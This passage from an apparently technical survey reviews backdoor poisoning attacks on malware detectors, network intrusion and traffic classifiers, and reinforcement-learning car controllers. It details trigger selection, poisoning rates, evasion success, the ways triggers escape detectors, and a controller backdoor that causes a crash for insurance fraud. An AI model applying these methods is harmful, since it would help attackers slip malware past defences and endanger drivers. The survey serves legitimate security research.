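### Rare values, common values and real combinations

The attacker then needs a value for each chosen feature. Severi and colleagues allowed only values that occur in real benign files, and compared three ways of picking them. The simplest is to pick the rarest value, because few clean files will have that value with a different label from the poisoned ones.

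Another, called CountAbsSHAP, is meant to find common values that tell the classifier little. It picks the value with the lowest

1/c + S

where c is the number of files with that value and S is the sum of the value's SHAP values in those files, ignoring signs. Because S is a sum and not an average, it grows with every file. If each file contributes 0.01, a value found in 10 files scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and a value found in 1,000 files scores just over 10. With equal weight on both terms, the formula can therefore end up preferring fairly rare values.

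Both of these methods treat each feature separately, whereas the combined strategy builds the trigger one feature at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. It takes the feature that most favours "benign", picks a common value of that feature that also favours "benign", and repeats the procedure on only the files with that value. For example, if the chosen value is version 9 of a build tool and 60,000 files have it, the next value must come from those 60,000 files. If 8,000 of them share that next value, the one after it must come from those 8,000.

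When the researchers chose each feature's value separately, no real file matched the trigger once it had three or four features. With the combined strategy, hundreds or thousands of real files still matched triggers of up to 32 features. Such a trigger is in-distribution as well as in-bounds, and the matches do the attacker little harm because the trigger follows existing benign files.

### Success with and without working files

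Severi and colleagues attacked a LightGBM decision-tree model and a four-layer neural network, each trained on 600,000 EMBER files. They added the trigger to benign files and left the labels unchanged. To measure success, they added the trigger to malware that a clean model had detected and calculated the share that the backdoored model missed. They did not subtract cases in which a clean model would also have missed the malware with the trigger added.

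When the attacker could change any feature and put an eight-feature trigger in 1% of the training files, 97% of malware evaded LightGBM with a trigger chosen by CountAbsSHAP, 85% with one made of the rarest values and 76% with one chosen by the combined strategy. With 16-feature triggers, all three evasion rates exceeded 99.8%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

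The neural network was harder to backdoor and needed larger triggers. With the combined strategy, 16-feature triggers succeeded on 89% of malware and 32-feature triggers on 95%. With CountAbsSHAP, the success rate of 16-feature triggers unexpectedly fell from 79% to 46% as the number of poisoned files rose from 3,000 to 12,000, and Severi and colleagues do not explain why.

These results come from editing rows. To alter real programs, the researchers had to give up 2,316 hashed features and 18 more that depended on others, which left 17. In the runs used to test defences, at a poisoning rate of 1%, CountAbsSHAP succeeded on 44% of malware against LightGBM, while the combined strategy succeeded on 17% against LightGBM and 15% against the neural network. Severi and colleagues describe the attack as only "slightly" weaker under this restriction, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.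 However, results varied between runs. An attacker who could only query LightGBM averaged 55% with the same 17 features, and doubling the poisoning rate restored the attack on LightGBM to roughly its unrestricted level.

They also altered 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran them in an isolated test environment. The LightGBM trigger could be added to 75 of the benign programs, and all 75 still behaved as benign. Only 47 of the malicious programs both received the trigger and remained malicious. Most failures occurred because a file was already larger than the size the trigger required. The trigger also set the operating-system version to 38078, which an analyst might well notice even though the value came from a real file.

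The combined strategy worked on other file types too. For PDF documents, a 30-feature trigger in 1.5% of the training data fooled the classifier on 79% of malicious files. For Android apps, the researchers only added entries to the lists of permissions and hardware that an app requests, and the attack succeeded 57% of the time with 2% of the training data poisoned.

### Are the stealthier triggers also weaker?

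Severi and colleagues tried three filters on the poisoned training data: Spectral Signatures, a clustering method and Isolation Forest. Isolation Forest did best. Using only the 32 most influential features, it found all 6,000 poisoned files when the attacker had chosen the trigger's values separately, but it also removed between 11,000 and 15,400 clean files. It found only about 200 of the files with a combined trigger. However, those combined triggers succeeded on 15% to 17% of malware, so the experiment did not show whether a trigger could be both hard to find and effective.

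In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's features fixed and varied their values. They attacked LightGBM on EMBER's 2018 edition and on 64-bit Windows programs from its successor, *EMBER2024* (2025). They poisoned 1% of the training data, using either random benign files or benign files that resembled malware. Their success rate counts only triggered malware that a clean model still detects, so it excludes cases in which the trigger evades detection without a backdoor.

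Two of their own methods did well. CorrCountAbsSHAP looks for values that have little influence and occur together in benign files. The other method takes the value at the 95th percentile of each feature. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the 2018 data, then the 2024 data. The last column refers to attacks that used malware-like files.

| Choice of values | Success with random files | Success with malware-like files | Poisoned files found by Isolation Forest |
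|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 78% / 16% | 98% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| CountAbsSHAP | 70% / 15% | 99% / 99% | 99.7% / 100% |
| Combined strategy | 47% / 7% | 87% / 72% | 0% / 3% |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 29% / 11% | 79% / 99% | 1% / 10% |
| 95th percentile | 46% / 10% | 94% / 93% | 6% / 29% |

The re-test confirms that rare values are effective but easy to detect. It also shows that an attacker can keep most of the effectiveness while largely avoiding detection, provided the poisoned files resemble malware. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *RAMP*. An ordinary benign file already looks benign, so the trigger does little to help a model classify it. If the file looks malicious, the trigger becomes the best clue to its label. Xin and colleagues therefore alter benign programs to look more like malware before adding the trigger.

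Utomo and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, and some results varied widely. The combined strategy's 72%, for example, has a standard deviation of about 18 points. They limited themselves to 17 and 19 features that an attacker could plausibly change but did not build any altered programs, so it is unknown how much of the success would carry over to working files.

### Jigsaw Puzzle: a trigger for one malware family

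The triggers above would protect anyone's malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that malware authors have little reason to protect their competitors, and presents a backdoor that activates only when the trigger appears in the attacker's own malware family (a group of related malicious programs).

Their Android classifier receives 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission, and the trigger sets a few dozen of them to "yes". The attacker looks for the set of features that minimises

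5 × (error on own malware) + (error on other malware) + (error on benign apps) + (penalty on trigger size)

where all the apps carry the trigger. An "error" is a departure from what the attacker wants, which is "benign" for their own malware and for benign apps and "malicious" for everyone else's malware. The calculation requires a poisoned model, and producing one requires a trigger, so the attacker improves the two in turn on a private copy. The attacker then adds the finished trigger to some benign apps and submits them with their labels unchanged.

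Even in a simple additive model, the same trigger can have different effects. Suppose the classifier flags any app that scores above 0 and the trigger lowers the score by 5. Malware from the attacker's family that scored 4 drops to −1 and passes, while other malware that scored 8 drops to 3 and is still flagged. A neural network can also learn to give the trigger more weight when certain family traits are present. The attacker never has to specify those traits, so even someone who knew the trigger features could not state the full condition that activates the backdoor.

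Yang and colleagues tested ten families in a dataset of 149,534 apps, poisoning 0.1% of the training set. The trigger protected between 74% and 98% of the chosen family's malware, but it also protected between 9% and 66% of other malware. The 66% was for the Cussul family, and the trigger for Tencentprotect protected 50% of other malware. Both families' features closely resembled those of malware in general. The triggers had between 17 and 47 features, and an average app has only about 50 features set to "yes", though Yang and colleagues argue that triggers of this size should not look unusual.

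They then limited the trigger to 2,171 features for which they could find code in benign apps, and included the side effects of inserting that code. Success for the three families they tested fell from 93%–98% to 79%–93%. They do not report running the altered apps. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that the success of earlier methods for modifying real Android apps was overestimated because the modified apps often could not be built or did not work properly.

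Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) reproduced both attacks in *PBP* to test a way of removing backdoors. In feature space, the combined strategy succeeded about 99% of the time against a neural network on EMBER, even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Jigsaw Puzzle, aimed at the Kuguo family, reached 83% at that rate and over 99% at rates of 1% or more. These poisoning rates are at least five times the one Yang and colleagues used. The main results do not show how much other malware the trigger protected.

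### Why searches for a universal trigger miss it

Many detectors assume that a trigger works on almost any input. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that moves every input into one class, but a selective trigger works only on one family and a fraction of the rest. STRIP blends a suspicious input with many clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it would with a universal trigger. If the trigger is selective, blending may dilute the family traits that the backdoor needs.

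Yang and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a detector ranks a backdoored case above a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. STRIP scored 0.80 against a universal trigger and below 0.49 against Jigsaw Puzzle. The strongest detector, MNTD, trains thousands of small models, half with random backdoors, and learns to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on test inputs. It scored 0.96 against the universal trigger and 0.92 against Severi and colleagues' combined strategy, but at most 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle.

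Selectivity is probably not the whole explanation. MNTD was given the hint that the universal trigger used features typical of benign apps, but no such hint about Jigsaw Puzzle. The models with the combined trigger also had a poisoning rate of 4%, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for Jigsaw Puzzle. MNTD also missed the triggers for Cussul and Tencentprotect, although they protected half or more of all other malware. Neural Cleanse's failure is even weaker evidence about selectivity, because Yang and colleagues did not report its result on a universal trigger. Even in clean models, Neural Cleanse found accidental triggers that changed about 21 features and worked on nearly all malware.

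A defender could search for triggers one malware family at a time, since a selective trigger should look universal within the family it protects. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to respond by splitting a family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger, or by protecting only new variants that the defender has not yet collected.

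## Experiments on network traffic

The author of a malicious program can edit the file and submit it, but someone attacking a traffic classifier has to send traffic. The victim's monitoring software then reduces that traffic to a few dozen numbers, often mixing it with the same computer's other activity. Some experiments put the trigger into packets or connections, as an attacker would have to, while others write it directly into finished flow records.

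### One field in a packet header

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) chose the time-to-live value for their trigger because they wanted one that a classifier could recognise reliably and that real traffic could produce. This value limits how many routers a packet can pass through. The sending computer sets it to a starting number, often 64 or 128, each router subtracts one, and a router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Packets in the same flow normally start from the same number and take the same route, so a monitor sees the same value in all of them. The researchers found a varying value in 7 of about two million flows in one public dataset, UNSW-NB15, and in 965 of about 2.3 million in another, CIC-IDS-2017.

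The trigger is a flow in which one packet's time-to-live differs by one from the rest. The classifier receives only summary statistics of the packets' values. Nine packets with the value 60 and one with 61 have a mean of 60.1 and a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. In a flow of 100 packets, the standard deviation would be about 0.1. The backdoored model therefore has to learn, roughly, that a small but nonzero standard deviation means "benign".

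Bachl and colleagues planted this backdoor in a random forest and a five-layer neural network. The models classified 99.8% to 100% of triggered attack flows as benign. On flows without the trigger, they still detected more than 99% of the attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 and 83% to 85% of those in UNSW-NB15, which the researchers considered consistent with earlier studies.

Although the trigger is easy to send, it is barely a semantic trigger. It needs no combination of values, and a varying time-to-live is so rare that it works almost like an out-of-bounds value. Anyone who sorted the training flows by variation in time-to-live would find the poisoned ones at once. Bachl and colleagues assume that nobody can do this, because a security company trains the model and sells it without the data.

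A buyer can still examine the model. The researchers set one feature to the same value in every flow, averaged the model's predictions, and repeated this for other values of the feature. In the backdoored network, the average prediction of "attack" fell sharply at small standard deviations of the time-to-live, which an expert could not explain. The curve for the mean time-to-live also looked odd, but the cause was an accidental difference between attack and normal traffic in the datasets. An odd curve therefore shows that an attacker could exploit the feature, but it doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

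Removing the backdoor was harder. Deleting little-used neurons from the network did not help, and further training on clean data took more computation than training a new model. For the random forest, the researchers cut off branches of the decision trees that clean traffic rarely reached. This brought the attack's success close to zero on UNSW-NB15, but about 30% remained on CIC-IDS-2017. They attribute the difference to the ordinary flows in that dataset whose time-to-live also varies, which keep some of the backdoor's branches in use. Fewer than a thousand such flows were enough, so a trigger made of common values might survive this kind of pruning even better. (Høyheim and colleagues tested their 2026 defence on the same time-to-live trigger.)

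### Why an attacker can't simply edit a flow record

A flow record exists only once the victim's software computes it. Chathoth and Lee (2025) point out in *PCAP-Backdoor* that an attacker would usually need access to the program that extracts the record's features to change them directly. An attacker with that access could probably suppress the record altogether and would have little use for a backdoor.

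An attacker can realistically poison finished records if the victim trains on a dataset that the attacker has published, but the attacker's later traffic must still produce the trigger values on the victim's monitor. Experiments that edit records in both the training and test data skip this step, so their success rates are an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, changed one or two features in records from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset with more than 80 features per flow. Timing features, such as the total time between packets in one direction, were the strongest single-feature triggers against their neural network. Packets-per-second features needed more poisoning.

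The paper's headline poisoning rate is 0.001%, or 100 records in a training set of ten million. At that level, however, the success rate for brute-force password attacks was only 28%. It rose to 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%.

Some of this ease may come from records that no real traffic could produce. The gaps between packets sent in one direction add up to the time between the first and last of those packets, so their total cannot exceed the flow's duration. If an experimenter raises the total without changing the duration, the record may become inconsistent, and a model could learn that inconsistency as the trigger. Similarly, the flow's packets per second should equal the sum of the rates in the two directions. Spelter and colleagues found that poisoning both the overall rate and the forward rate achieved nearly 100% success, while either was a weaker trigger alone. They left the backward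 rate unchanged, so the rates in the two directions may no longer have added up to the overall rate.

The researchers also tested whether a defender could find the poisoned feature. They changed one feature at a time and recorded how easily the model switched to "benign". This search alone ranked the poisoned feature 21st in one example, because the model was naturally more sensitive to other features. They then compared the suspect model with one trained on a small set of trusted data and ranked the features by the difference. Flow duration ranked first when it was the trigger, but the total time between backward packets ranked second when it was the trigger, behind an untouched feature. The paper nevertheless describes the separation as unambiguous.

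Pruning neurons and retraining reduced the attack's success to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning rates. At 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the backdoor had worked every time, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* also edits records, adding a packet-timing trigger to some of the old examples that the detector stores for retraining. The detector learns new kinds of attack in four rounds and stores 1% to 10% of the earlier examples. In six of the nine combinations of storage size and round, it classified 95% to 100% of triggered flows as benign.

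The other three estimates are 150%, 199% and 220%, which is impossible for a success rate. The researchers divided the increase in misclassified flows over a clean model by the number of newly triggered flows, rather than counting triggered flows directly. In one case there were only 20 new flows, so ordinary differences between two trained models could be larger than the trigger's effect. In the other two, triggered flows from an earlier round were still in the test data. The six plausible figures come from the same method, so they are less certain than a direct count would be.

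Overall accuracy fell from 99.95% to 97.76% at worst. The average F1 score, with each class weighted equally, fell from 0.996 to 0.893. A defender monitoring the F1 score would see a larger drop, but the rarest class had only two test examples, so one or two mistakes could account for much of it.

### How connections become features

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi and colleagues come closer to real traffic by building the trigger from whole connections, which then determine the features.

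Each row their classifier receives summarises the connections that share a time window, an internal computer and a destination port. The row includes sums, minima and maxima, counts of connections by protocol and by how they ended, and the number of distinct outside addresses.

Suppose malware on a laptop opens three connections to the same port within one window. They last 2.0, 5.0 and 0.8 seconds, send 10, 30 and 6 packets, and go to two outside addresses. The attacker then adds two connections to a third address. One lasts 0.1 seconds and sends 2 packets, and the other lasts 9.0 seconds and sends 50. The invented figures below show how the row changes.

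| Feature | Malware alone | With two added connections | Possible direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 3 | 5 | up |
| Different outside addresses | 2 | 3 | up |
| Sum of durations | 7.8 s | 16.9 s | up |
| Shortest duration | 0.8 s | 0.1 s | down |
| Longest duration | 5.0 s | 9.0 s | up |
| Sum of packets sent | 46 | 98 | up |
| Fewest packets sent | 6 | 2 | down |
| Most packets sent | 30 | 50 | up |

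An attacker who can only add connections can move each feature in just one direction. The final value also depends on what the malware was doing. The same two connections would bring the sum of durations to 16.9 seconds here and to 60 seconds in a busier window. Because the same added connections can produce different rows, the model has to learn a condition that holds over a range of values, such as "at least five connections, one of them under 0.2 seconds".

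### The five phases of the attack

The attacker controls one or a few computers on the victim's network, whose traffic ends up in the training data. As Severi and colleagues set out the scenario, this attacker cannot change labels but has a small dataset that resembles the victim's. The main target is a classifier that distinguishes the traffic of a botnet called Neris from ordinary traffic in a recording known as CTU-13. The attacker prepares the trigger in five phases:

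1. Choose the eight features that most influence the classifier. If the attacker can query the classifier, SHAP supplies the ranking. Otherwise the attacker trains a decision tree on the small dataset and ranks features by how well they separate the two classes.
2. Give each feature an ideal value, near the 95th percentile of that feature in the non-target class, which here is the botnet traffic.
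3. Search the recorded data for the real example closest to those eight values.
4. Find the contiguous connections behind that example that produce its values. These connections are the trigger.
5. Insert them into the benign traffic of the controlled computer, and later into the malicious traffic that the attacker wants to hide.

The third phase is needed because the second treats each feature separately. For example, the 95th percentile might be 40 for the number of connections and 6,000 for the total packets sent, but there may be no real window with both values. A recorded example is certain to be a combination that traffic can produce, but the attacker has to give up the ideal values to use one.

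High trigger values suit an attacker who can add connections but not remove them. If 95% of botnet windows contain at most 40 connections, the attacker can bring nearly all of them up to 40 by opening more, but could not produce a trigger of 3 connections in a window that already had 10. The 95th percentile also avoids the most extreme values, which would attract attention.

The trigger hides malicious traffic by making it look more like the botnet. This works because the training data contains these botnet-like values in traffic labelled "benign", so the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless activity. This choice of trigger also makes the measured success rates more convincing. Adding typical botnet behaviour to botnet traffic should not fool a clean model, so the backdoor probably accounts for most of the effect. By contrast, Pleiter and colleagues' in-bounds triggers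 on particle collisions moved most rows into the target class without any poisoning.

Some genuine botnet traffic has values similar to the trigger's. Unless the trigger's combination of values is rare in that traffic, the model may fail to learn the backdoor, or the backdoor may also hide other attackers' malware.

### Making the added connections look ordinary

Connections taken from a real example can include many that the trigger doesn't need, such as connections to other ports. Severi and colleagues therefore tried a reduced trigger, the smallest contiguous run of connections that still produces the chosen values. This leaves fewer connections to notice, but they may still look unusual beside the computer's normal traffic because they come from other traffic.

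Their other approach keeps the fields that determine the eight features and fills in the rest to resemble benign traffic. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. The variables here are the fields of a connection record: protocol, service, ports, how the connection ended, and the packets and bytes in each direction. The attacker learns the probabilities from benign traffic, fixes the fields that the trigger requires, and draws the others at random from the tables.

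Severi and colleagues illustrate this with TCP connections to port 80. Most web traffic uses TCP to deliver data reliably, and port 80 is the standard port for unencrypted web pages. If 90% of benign TCP connections to port 80 carry web traffic and 80% of web connections close normally (invented figures), the network generates a normally closed web connection in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases. It next draws a packet count typical of such connections, and then a byte count typical of that many packets. Drawing every field separately would sometimes produce unrealistic combinations, such as a name lookup on the web port or a million bytes in three packets.

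However, a Bayesian network learns what is common and does not encode the rules of TCP. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that it may generate connections the protocol does not allow. For instance, a TCP connection needs several packets to open and close, so a normally closed connection cannot have only one packet in each direction. The attacker also controls only part of each connection. The server at the other end determines how many packets and bytes to return, unless the attacker runs that server too.

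### How well the attack worked

Severi and colleagues attacked a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, and a neural network. They repeated each experiment five times. Against gradient boosting, the attack succeeded on up to 70% of botnet examples with 0.1% of the training set poisoned, and on up to 95% with 1% poisoned. It succeeded less often against the plain neural network, at rates of about 40% to 70%.

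The difference between the models may come from how they use the features. A decision tree compares feature values with thresholds, and a few comparisons can isolate a region that contains all the poisoned examples. A neural network adds up contributions from all its inputs, including those that vary with the malware's activity.

An attacker can build successful triggers without knowing or querying the victim's classifier, by using rankings from their own decision tree. The reduced trigger followed the same pattern as the full one but had lower average success. The generated trigger worked over a range of poisoning rates.

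The attack was much less successful when the classifier used learned features. An auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, turned each example into a new list of numbers for the classifier. The success rate was then 6.6% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 63.4% at 10%. Each compressed number depends on many original fields, so changing eight fields may not affect these numbers consistently. An attacker with a few computers would also find it hard to supply a tenth of a large network's training data unnoticed.

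### How visible the poisoned traffic was

Severi and colleagues used Isolation Forest to look for the poisoned examples and obtained scores between 0.045 and 0.099, out of a perfect 1. They concluded that the detector was ineffective but gave no score for random guessing. On measures that combine precision and recall, random guessing scores roughly the share of examples that are poisoned, or between 0.01 and 0.02 if that share is 1%.

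By that measure, Isolation Forest did several times better than chance, so the poisoned examples differ statistically from clean ones. The search is still of little practical use, because most of the traffic it flags is clean. A defender could perhaps combine this weak signal with others, for example by adding up anomaly scores for each computer, since all the poisoned connections come from a few machines.

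The researchers also compared the connection records themselves using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distances between clean and poisoned data stayed below 0.24, which was the distance between the clean training and test data. Generated triggers were close to the original distribution.

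A distance of 0.24 is not small, though. If web traffic makes up half the connections in one dataset and three-quarters in another, the distance for that field is about 0.22, and a network administrator would notice such a change on a single computer. The benchmark shows that poisoning changes the data less than the natural difference between two recordings. Individual connections could still look strange, because the distance compares overall frequencies and not the plausibility of each record.

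### Bursts of packets from one device

Chathoth and Lee insert packets instead of whole connections. Their attacker owns a device whose benign traffic the victim uses for training. The victim collects all the malicious examples from trusted sources, and the attacker can't alter them or influence the labels. In their view, the attacker only needs to know which features the victim uses and doesn't need access to the software that computes them.

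The trigger is a short burst of extra packets that resemble the device's own. The victim's software computes 115 running statistics, such as the average and spread of packet sizes for each sender and each pair of computers, so a burst also changes the statistics for nearby packets. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds similar bursts to malicious traffic. The attacker doesn't change the original malicious packets, so the attack they carry should still work.

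Chathoth and Lee tested this on recordings from a small industrial control system and from household devices. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 39% for traffic of the Mirai botnet to 98% for one kind of flooding attack and for an attack that forges local network addresses. When they combined several kinds of attack in one classifier, the rate was 85% for the industrial system and 72% for the household devices. They suspect that the rate was lowest for Mirai because each device in that recording contributed few packets. The backdoor worked better when the burst was packed more tightly and, generally, when it was longer.

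Chathoth and Lee state in their summary that poisoning 1% of the data or less is enough, but their main results all use 2% and their comparison of different models uses 10%. As a baseline, they counted how many malicious examples an attacker would have to relabel as "benign" to make the classifier miss every attack, which took between 15% and 80% of the labels. But relabelling is meant to ruin the classifier for everyone, so the comparison does not measure how efficient their backdoor is relative to other backdoors.

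Chathoth and Lee do not report a clean model's predictions on the same malicious traffic with the bursts added, which would be a more useful comparison. The added packets resemble benign traffic and change the averages, so they might disguise some attacks even without poisoning.

To test the attack's stealth, the researchers first checked an example in Wireshark, a program for inspecting packets, which gave no warnings about the added packets. They then compared the model's internal activity on genuine benign traffic with its activity on triggered attacks that it had classified as benign. If the activity differed clearly, the two kinds of traffic should form separate clusters. Instead, the triggered attacks were spread over both clusters, and a measure of separation was higher for three clusters (0.73) than for two (0.62).

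Triggered attacks are spread over both clusters, which is evidence that this detector would fail. The separation scores add little evidence, because benign traffic from several kinds of device may well form several clusters without any triggered traffic. A defender who finds a third cluster still cannot tell whether any of the clusters contains triggered traffic.

### A different trigger for every flow

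Each of these triggers follows the same rule in every flow. *TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) instead uses a neural network to calculate a new trigger for each flow. The victim model identifies which application produced encrypted traffic, such as a video service or a chat program, from the sizes of 256 successive packets. Encryption hides the packets' contents but leaves their sizes visible.

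The generator takes the packet sizes of the current and previous flows and returns how many bytes to add to each packet. The method rounds these numbers, replaces negative ones with zero and limits each packet to 1,514 bytes, the usual maximum. Packets of 200, 1,400 and 90 bytes might become 201, 1,400 and 91 bytes. The intended recipient can discard the padding.

Ning and colleagues train the generator and the classifier in turns. The classifier learns to give clean flows their correct label and padded flows the attacker's label. The generator then adjusts its padding to minimise

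(classification error) + λ × (size of the padding)

where λ sets how heavily large padding counts. The two networks in effect agree on a code. This requires an attacker who trains the classifier and hands it to the victim, a position that Severi and colleagues consider increasingly unrealistic. The attacker also poisoned 20% of the examples outside the target class.

With that much control, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of flows against one type of network and 99.8% against another. Accuracy on clean flows was about 98%. The padding increased the traffic by 0.02%, usually adding zero or one byte per packet. A fixed wave added to the packet sizes succeeded on 62% and 56% of flows and increased the traffic by 41%. A fixed block of maximum-size packets succeeded on only 12%. Ning and colleagues think the block failed because the victim examines an arbitrary section of each flow, which may cut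 off the block, while the calculated padding covers the whole flow.

They repeated the test on a second task, recognising traffic from virtual private networks, and reported exactly the same success rates for all six combinations of attack and network. That is very unlikely for two different tasks, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Five detectors designed for images found none of the TrojanFlow backdoors, although all five flagged the fixed block. These detectors search for a universal trigger, which TrojanFlow does not have. The fixed block hardly worked, so the detectors' success against it is weak evidence of how they would perform against stronger fixed triggers. Retraining the model on a tenth of the clean data lowered TrojanFlow's success rate by only about five percentage points.

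TrojanFlow's padding, like CatBack's calculated change to a table row, is hard to describe as a semantic trigger. Although every packet size is ordinary, nobody can state the condition that the flow meets. It is also unclear how well a code of single bytes would survive on a real network, where equipment may split packets or encrypt them again before they reach the monitor.

*Backdoor Poisoning of Encrypted Traffic Classifiers* (Holodnak, Brown and colleagues, 2022) also used padding as a trigger. Chathoth and Lee object that this work assumes the attacker can access the feature extractor. Two of its researchers, Holodnak and Matterer, later worked with Severi on the attack that uses whole connections. Padding changes packet and byte statistics but not the number of connections, whereas added connections change both. If a monitor groups traffic into windows, the later attack should therefore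 be able to change more features, but its activity should also be more visible.

### Models pretrained on traffic

Researchers have also built larger traffic models that first learn general patterns from unlabelled packets and then adapt to a particular task. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in one of these models. Nassiri and colleagues' attack on tabular foundation models used network datasets, but those models take rows of precomputed features as input, not packets.

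The triggers that could work on a model depend on what data it takes as input. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes the inputs of several models. ET-BERT uses the contents of a flow's first five packets, which are usually encrypted, but not their headers. YaTC and NetMamba also use only the first five packets, but they include the headers and arrange the data in a form resembling an image. netFound uses headers, contents, the time between packets and total bytes, taken from bursts that may come from different parts of a flow.

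ET-BERT would therefore not receive the time-to-live trigger, because the value is in the header, but YaTC could in principle learn it. Severi and colleagues' trigger depends on statistics over many connections, so a model that reads five packets of a single flow would not receive it. netFound reads more of each flow and could respond to timing or volume. The nearest existing test for a model that reads encrypted contents is a version of TrojanFlow that altered bytes inside individual packets. It succeeded on 99.8% of them, again with an attacker who controlled the training.

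## Simulations of controllers that read a system state

A traffic classifier labels one flow and has no influence on the next. A controller acts, and its actions change what it reads afterwards. Most controllers in backdoor experiments learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the controller reads the state, a list of measurements such as speeds and distances, and chooses an action, such as an acceleration. The environment, usually a simulator, returns a new state and a number called the reward, which is higher when things go well. The rule that assigns an action to each state is the policy, typically a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum as large as possible:

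r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An attacker who can add reward for a harmful action in certain states can teach the policy to take that action in those states.

Speeds and distances almost never repeat exactly, so the trigger has to be a region of the state space rather than one exact state. An example is every state in which the car's own speed is between 3.8 and 4.2 metres per second and the car in front is less than 2.6 metres away. An attacker doesn't need access to the sensors to use such a trigger, because anyone who can influence the system can steer it into the region. The readings will then be true, so a check for falsified sensor data would find nothing wrong. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes these instant triggers from sequential ones, which span several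 steps.

### A crash trigger made of two speeds and a gap

The driving controller that Wang and colleagues attacked is designed to remove stop-and-go waves. These waves form without any obstacle because human drivers react late and then brake too hard. A single automated car can smooth them out. They simulated 21 vehicles, one of them automated, on a ring road 230 metres long. The reward was higher when all vehicles drove close to a desired speed and changed speed little. The clean controller took about 50 seconds to even out the traffic, which then moved at roughly 3.8 metres per second with gaps of about 5 metres.

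The controller reads the automated car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. The attacker drives the car in front. In what Wang and colleagues call the insurance attack, the attacker brakes, the automated car accelerates into the attacker's car, and the attacker claims damages, since many countries hold the driver behind responsible.

To find suitable states, the researchers estimated from simulated traffic how drivers' reaction times, braking rates and safe distances vary. They then kept only states that had at least a 95% probability of satisfying the physical limits on speed and distance. For the crash, the gap also had to be short enough that a human follower would need to brake hard. The attacker's car had to be going too fast for the space ahead of it, so that any driver in its place would slow down.

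The harmful action is an acceleration large enough to cause a collision within one second. With v for the automated car's speed, u for the leader's speed, g for the gap, a for the acceleration and τ for the time, the condition is

vτ + aτ² > g + uτ

by a margin of at least 5 centimetres. The trigger's centre is v = 4.02 m/s, u = 1.99 m/s and g = 2.36 m, with an acceleration of 0.66 m/s². The left side is 4.02 + 0.66 = 4.68 metres and the right side is 2.36 + 1.99 = 4.35 metres, so the cars collide. Even with no acceleration, the automated car would close 2.03 of the 2.36 metres in that second. Most of what the backdoor has to do is stop the car from braking.

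Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor in a controller that had already learned its task. They recorded 80,000 genuine states with the actions the controller chose, added 800 trigger states paired with harmful actions, and retrained the controller on the mixture. The actions function much like labels in this training data, so the method resembles dirty-label poisoning at a rate of about 1% and requires no tampering with rewards.

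In the test, the attacker's car slowed to about 2.2 m/s for one second. The automated car, travelling 2.17 metres behind at 3.99 m/s, accelerated and hit it. In the same situation, the clean controller braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided a collision, so the manoeuvre alone did not cause the crash. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs with different starting conditions. When the attacker did not brake, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.198, against 469.210 for the clean one.

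A state can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger's centre. On a two-lane ring, the centre was a speed of 4.49 m/s for the automated car, 2.37 m/s for the leader and a gap of 2.56 m, with an acceleration of 0.69 m/s². In the test, the speeds were 3.80 m/s and 1.81 m/s, and the gap was 2.08 m. The controller accelerated at 0.09 m/s², which by the formula above was exactly enough to touch the car in front. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run, but it suggests that the backdoor's effect fades gradually towards the edge of the trigger region.

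A separate congestion attack uses a much milder trigger state, centred on 3.94 m/s, 3.35 m/s and 12.31 m. When the leader slowed slightly, the backdoored controller braked at 2.1 m/s², where the clean one would have accelerated gently. Five seconds later, another trigger region made it speed up again. Stop-and-go waves returned within half a minute of the first braking, and some vehicles stopped completely. The source of the waves is hard to identify because they travel backwards through the traffic, away from the attacker.

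Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that more complicated controllers do not require more trigger samples. Its main condition is N ≥ (4√π·R/ε)⁵, where N is the number of samples, R is the range of a traffic quantity such as reaction time, and ε is the permitted error in estimating its distribution. For N = 800, the formula guarantees only an error below about 1.9 times R, which almost any estimate would satisfy. The proof therefore does not explain why 800 samples were enough in the experiments.

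### How unusual the trigger states were

To check whether their triggers would stand out, the researchers used the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a state x lies from the average state m, taking into account how the measurements vary together:

d = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

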